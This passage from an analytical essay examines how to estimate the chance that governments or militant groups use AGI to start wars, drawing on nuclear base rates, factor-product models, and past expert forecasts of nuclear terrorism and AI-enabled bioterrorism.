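The "rule of three" instead estimates how high the yearly chance could be without making the quiet years surprising. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of 81 quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^81, which falls to 5% when p is close to 3/81. This gives an upper bound of about 3.7% a year, and the true figure could be far lower.

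Including 1945 gives one year of use in 82, so the estimate becomes 2/84, or 2.4%, twice the first estimate. Forecasters also differed over which events to count in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some counted no relevant events, some counted one or two, and some left out the Second World War as too exceptional to learn from. One team noted that such choices could change an estimate "by an order of magnitude, or even more".

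### Counting wars or countries

Counting calendar years is only one way to divide up the record. We could also count the sixteen wars that nuclear powers fought against states without nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2010, or add up the years that each country has had nuclear weapons. Those years total about 500, depending on when one thinks Israel and India became nuclear powers.

| What is counted | Number without nuclear use | Chance for the next one (Laplace) | Upper bound (rule of three) |
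|---|---|---|---|
| Years, 1946–2026 | 81 | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Wars against non-nuclear states, 1945–2010 | 16 | 5.6% | 19% |
| Years of one country having the bomb | About 500 | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The estimates differ by a factor of 28, but much of the gap is because one is per war, one is per year and one is per country per year. Sixteen wars in 65 years is about one every four years, so 5.6% per war is about 1.4% a year. Nine nuclear powers, each with a 0.2% chance per year, have a combined chance of about 1.8% a year. For a world like today's, the three methods roughly agree.

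The two counts give different results if the number of nuclear powers changes. With twenty nuclear powers instead of nine, the count by country would give 3.9% a year, while the count by calendar year would still give 1.2%. This is a serious problem for estimating the risk from AGI, which could go from one owner to dozens within a few years.

### Which past cases resemble AGI

If governments treat AGI like a nuclear bomb, the figure of 1.2% a year is a reasonable starting estimate. But if they treat it like radio or radar, almost any government that starts a war will use it. By the standard count, 95 wars between states began from 1816 to 2007, or about one every two years. At that rate, the chance of at least one new war in a given year is about 40%. Once armies everywhere had AGI, the chance that some government would start a war with its help would also be roughly 40% a year, even if AGI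 had made no government more willing to fight.

Attacks on a rival's AGI programme are better compared to peacetime attacks on nuclear programmes. Counting the Israeli strikes of 1981 and 2007 and the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026, there have been four in 81 years, or about 5% a year. But Israel took part in all four, and two came in the last two years, so a steady 5% describes the risk poorly.

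AGI may belong to none of these classes. No earlier weapon could advise a leader on whether to fight, and none could be copied as easily as software. Using a base rate also means assuming that the chance stays about the same each year, but the period just after one country gets AGI may be unlike later years, as it was with the atomic bomb.

### Numbers for the four factors

A base rate combines everything that has to happen before an actor starts a war. The four factors introduced at the start (aim, access, preference and completion) separate these conditions. The values in this table are illustrations, not forecasts, and cover one actor over ten years.

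| Factor | Government, low | Government, high | Militant group, low | Militant group, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | 2% | 30% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Access | 50% | 95% | 20% | 90% |
| Preference | 10% | 80% | 5% | 50% |
| Completion | 30% | 80% | 1% | 20% |
| **Product** | 0.03% | 18% | 0.00001% | 0.45% |

The government's high product is about 600 times its low product. Aim contributes a factor of 15 to this spread, preference 8, completion less than 3 and access about 2, so most of the uncertainty comes from willingness. For the militant group, the high product is 45,000 times the low one. Aim contributes a factor of 50. Completion contributes 20, much more than for the government, because it is very unclear whether a group with AGI could carry out such a plan.

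Evidence can narrow some of these ranges. The United States used the strongest AI it had in the Iran war, so 10% looks too low for a major power's preference. Changing that figure to 80% raises the low estimate for a government from 0.03% to 0.24%, and most of the remaining spread then comes from uncertainty about aim.

Multiplying four low values together also exaggerates the range if someone's errors about the factors are unrelated, because a value that is too low will often go with another that is too high. In that case, if we treat each pair in the table as a 90% range, the combined 90% range for the government is roughly 0.1% to 4.5%. But someone who trusts governments too much will probably be too low on several factors at once, and then the wider range is more appropriate.

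Someone who thinks the low and high cases for the government are equally likely should put the chance at about 9%, the average of 0.03% and 18%. That average would barely change if the low case were a hundred times lower. A figure midway between the two cases in order of magnitude can therefore be much too low.

The factors can also be correlated, which can change the product a great deal. Suppose 1% of militant groups want to start a war and, among all groups, 20% will get AGI, 10% would prefer it to other means and 5% could complete the plan. Multiplying these figures gives one group in 100,000. But if groups that want a war try harder, perhaps 60% of them will get AGI, 50% will prefer it and 15% will succeed, which gives 45 in 100,000.

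Correlation can also lower the result. If police watch the most eager groups so closely that only 10% get AGI and only 1% of those that prefer it succeed, the chance is one in 200,000, even if 50% still prefer it.

### One government or a thousand groups

If n actors decide independently and each has a chance p of starting a war, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 1,000 militant groups each have a 0.01% chance over ten years, the chance that at least one starts a war is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. That is higher than the risk from one government with a 1% chance over the same period.

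No survey or case study could distinguish a 0.01% chance that a given group acts from a 0.001% chance, yet that difference changes the chance that at least one of the thousand groups acts from 9.5% to 1%. With 500 groups and the illustrative values in the table, the chance that at least one acts ranges from 0.005% to 90%, which is so wide that it is almost no help in making decisions.

The combined chance can be about the same even if the groups aren't alike. If 999 of them would never start a war and one has a 10% chance of doing so, the combined chance is 10%. But in that case a government could remove nearly all the danger by stopping one group, if it knew which one. The record of unconventional attacks looks more like this second case, because three groups caused the main surges.

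Independence is also doubtful, because many groups would depend on the same few AI systems. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI company's safeguards fail completely. If they fail, each of 1,000 groups has a 1% chance of starting a war, and if they hold, none does. Each group's overall chance is still 0.01%, but the chance that at least one starts a war falls from 9.5% to about 1%. If the safeguards do fail, about ten groups would be expected to start wars. The formula therefore overstates the chance that any group acts and misses the risk that many act at once.

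### Two old forecasts of nuclear attack

Experts have made similar forecasts before, and two of them are now old enough to look back on. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), the American senator Richard Lugar surveyed 85 security specialists. On average, they gave a 29% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The median was 20%, and answers ranged from 0 to 100%. 79% thought terrorists, rather than a government, would be responsible if such an attack happened.

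No such attack has happened. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, judged that the specialists had predicted poorly. That is fair to those who were nearly certain of an attack, but a little harsh on those who said 20%, since they thought a decade without one was 80% likely.

Booker and colleagues also noticed that about 16% of the specialists gave an answer between 50% and 59%, compared with about 1% in each adjacent bracket. Many of them probably said 50%, which people often say when they have no idea. Answers like that raise the average without adding information. Lugar and his staff also picked the specialists themselves, and they meant the survey to draw attention to weapons proliferation.

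Lugar's report put the combined risk of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues could not work out how the report reached these figures, but it probably used the rule for independent events. The ten-year medians for the four kinds of attack were 20%, 20%, 15% and 40%, and 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.6 is 67%. The same calculation with the five-year medians gives 48%. If the report did use this rule, its high totals depended on treating the four kinds of attack as unrelated, although the same groups might attempt several of them.

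*A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) works through an example in which two groups worldwide are able and willing to attempt a nuclear attack, and each has a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in any year. A group that makes an attempt has a 20% chance of obtaining a weapon or the material for one. If it does, it has a 40% chance of ending up with a working weapon, and then a 70% chance of setting it off at a target. Each attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056. With an average of 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly chance of an attack is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4%, and the ten-year chance is 29%.

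This matches the average in Lugar's survey, but Bunn said the match was a coincidence. He offered the values as one plausible set, and showed that halving two of the success rates would reduce the ten-year figure to 8%. To estimate willingness, Bunn counted three to six known attempts in fifteen years, which suggests that each group had a 10–20% chance of trying in a year. He used 30% to allow for undetected attempts. With 10–20% instead, his model gives 11–21% over ten years.

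Twenty years have now passed without a nuclear terrorist attack. If Bunn's estimate of 3.4% a year was right, there was an even chance of this, so the record doesn't refute it. The record does favour the analysts who put the risk at 1% per decade, but only by about two to one. It is much stronger evidence against the physicist Richard Garwin's estimate of 20% a year. Arms Control Wonk (2007) pointed out that this rate implied a near-certain attack within twenty years, and the chance of reaching late 2026 without one would have been less than 2%. A few decades without an attack can show that a very high estimate was probably wrong, but that does little to distinguish moderate estimates from low ones.

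### Recent forecasts about nuclear weapons and AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament included 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030. The median among four nuclear experts was 4.5%. Laplace's rule would have given about 9% for the same eight years, so the forecasters evidently thought that deterrence or the taboo had lowered the risk more than the record alone suggests.

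They also disagreed with Lugar's specialists about whether states or non-state actors were more dangerous. When the institute asked who would be first to use a nuclear weapon against a nuclear power or its ally by 2030, superforecasters gave Russia 1% and all non-state actors together 0.02%. Some doubted that a terrorist group could get a nuclear weapon without a state's help, but a group with AGI might not need that help.

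The Forecasting Research Institute's later report on the tournament, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, examined the 38 questions that had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Forecasters who were more accurate on these short-term questions were no more or less worried about the long term than the others, so we can't use their records to decide whose view of future wars to trust.

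The format of a question can greatly change people's estimates of small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed the public about human extinction, and estimates were about a million times lower when people answered in odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages, according to the discussion below its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Experts' estimates probably vary less with the format, but the institute had not tested this.

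The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that comes closer to AI misuse. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025. In a scenario where AI raised the risk to 1.25%, the experts thought strong safeguards would lower it to 0.4%.

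These figures include accidents, so they don't measure how many people want an epidemic. A follow-up by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, is more informative about the link between ability and risk. It asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a trial in which beginners attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with AI to succeed, but only 5% did, slightly fewer than in the group without it. When the forecasters learned this, their median estimate of the epidemic risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

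They also said that if a later trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, they would put the risk at 0.7%, roughly double. That is less than the proportional increase Hendrycks and colleagues assumed, perhaps partly because accidents and trained scientists already account for some of the risk.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) treated willingness as a separate factor. He estimated how many people could cause an epidemic on their own and multiplied this by the share who would try in a given year, among other factors. In his main scenario, AI raised the number of people able to do this elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rose only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1%. He assumed that most of the people AI newly enabled would be less likely to try than trained biologists, who know the option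 exists and expect to succeed. If long training instead screens out violent people, his model understates the increase in risk.

Righetti found willingness one of the hardest terms to estimate. He compared it with past plots involving unconventional weapons, attempts to assassinate American presidents, and the number of people with extreme beliefs who act on them. The first comparison suggested about 0.01 attempts per million people a year and the second about 0.1. Forecasters' answers for science graduates ran from 0.01 to 100, a ten-thousandfold range. Righetti thought some forecasters must have misread the question, and that governments with secret intelligence might make better estimates.

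Two works on AI and war stop short of giving probabilities. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst possible futures, scores scenarios from 1 to 10 for likelihood and for the chance of permanent catastrophe. Martin called war the biggest threat, with moderate plausibility and high severity. The scores come from what he calls "initial intuition and judgement", and a 6 doesn't mean twice the chance of a 3. In a 2019 survey he drew on, researchers divided the probability among kinds of AI catastrophe and rated their confidence in their answers at only 2 out of 7.

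*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* breaks the danger into products like the ones above. One multiplies the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers join on opposing sides, the chance that the fighting escalates and the chance that nobody calms it down. The paper gives no numbers for these factors. It calls an increase in terrorist attempts "likely", meaning that the number will probably rise, and warns that the word doesn't indicate by how much. On the British intelligence scale that the paper uses, "likely" means 55–75%, so a reader could mistake a 60% chance of some increase for a 60% chance of an attack.

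### Are such forecasts inflated?

The political scientist John Mueller has long argued that experts exaggerate threats like nuclear terrorism. He listed twenty obstacles a terrorist group would have to overcome and calculated that, with an even chance of overcoming each, it would succeed about once in a million attempts. Michael Levi, who also studied the subject, showed how much the result depends on the inputs. With ten obstacles and an 80% chance of overcoming each, the group would succeed about one time in ten.

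Anyone can make such a product smaller by dividing the plan into more steps. The result also assumes that success at one step doesn't make the next one easier. If getting past ten of Mueller's obstacles shows that a group is capable enough to have a 90% chance at each of the others, then a group starting out has about a one in 3,000 chance of getting past them all, rather than one in a million.

AGI could help a group with every obstacle at once. If it raised the chance of overcoming each of Mueller's twenty obstacles from 50% to 80%, the overall chance would rise to 1.2%, about 12,000 times higher. His low figure therefore offers little reassurance about a group with AGI. It also covers only one attempt, and the number of attempts depends on how many groups want to make one.

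Mueller's charge of exaggeration is right about Garwin's forecast and the more alarmed of Lugar's specialists. Experts who spend their careers on a danger may come to overrate it, and workshop organizers rarely invite people who aren't worried about it. In the laboratory trial, too, the virologists overestimated AI's help by more than the superforecasters did. But forecasters also underestimated AI's progress, so it would be wrong to discount every high estimate about AI by assuming that experts always exaggerate.

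### Adversaries who adapt

Gerald Brown and Tony Cox raised a deeper objection in 2011, arguing that fixed probabilities can mislead people who assess terrorism, because attackers learn about the defences and change their plans. Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist may move to another city when the first one strengthens its defences. The defender's estimate also reflects what the defender knows, while the attacker will decide using different information.

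Suppose that, of the groups planning to use AGI to start a war, 60% would use a company's service and the rest would download a model. If the service were completely blocked and two-thirds of the blocked groups downloaded a model instead, the danger would fall by only 20%, rather than the 60% an analyst might expect. Acting on the estimate would have changed its access and preference terms.

Bunn had anticipated part of this. He assumed that groups would choose the route they thought most likely to work, and that better security would discourage some attempts and lead other groups to recruit more people. But he adjusted his numbers by hand, and his model doesn't calculate how an attacker would respond. A model of the attacker's choices could do that, but whoever built it would have to guess what the attacker wants and knows, so the same difficulty would remain.

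Governments adapt to forecasts too. If a respected institute announced a 30% chance that a rival would attack a country's AGI programme, that country might prepare to strike first, so the forecast could help cause a war between the two.

### The estimate hidden in a refusal

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give a number still act on one. For example, a safeguard that costs $100 million and would cut the chance of a trillion-dollar war by a tenth is worth buying if the chance of that war is above 0.1%. A government that trusts these figures but rejects the safeguard is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it never states a number. Bunn made a similar point about nuclear terrorism, noting that even a 1% chance per decade of an attack costing $4 trillion means an expected loss of $4 billion a year.

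This is a good reason to state assumptions, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate. The argument can also justify almost any expense if the imagined disaster is large enough. An official could reasonably reject a safeguard for other reasons, such as doubting that it would work. Scouras suggests in *Framing the Questions* that trying to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war could help policymakers even if it never produces a precise figure.

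People can also repeat a published number without its caveats. Lugar wrote that his survey was not meant to be scientific, but Booker and colleagues found that most of the documents citing it repeated the results at face value. Bunn and Righetti guarded against this by listing each input separately, so a reader who thinks fewer people want a catastrophe can change that input and recalculate the risk.
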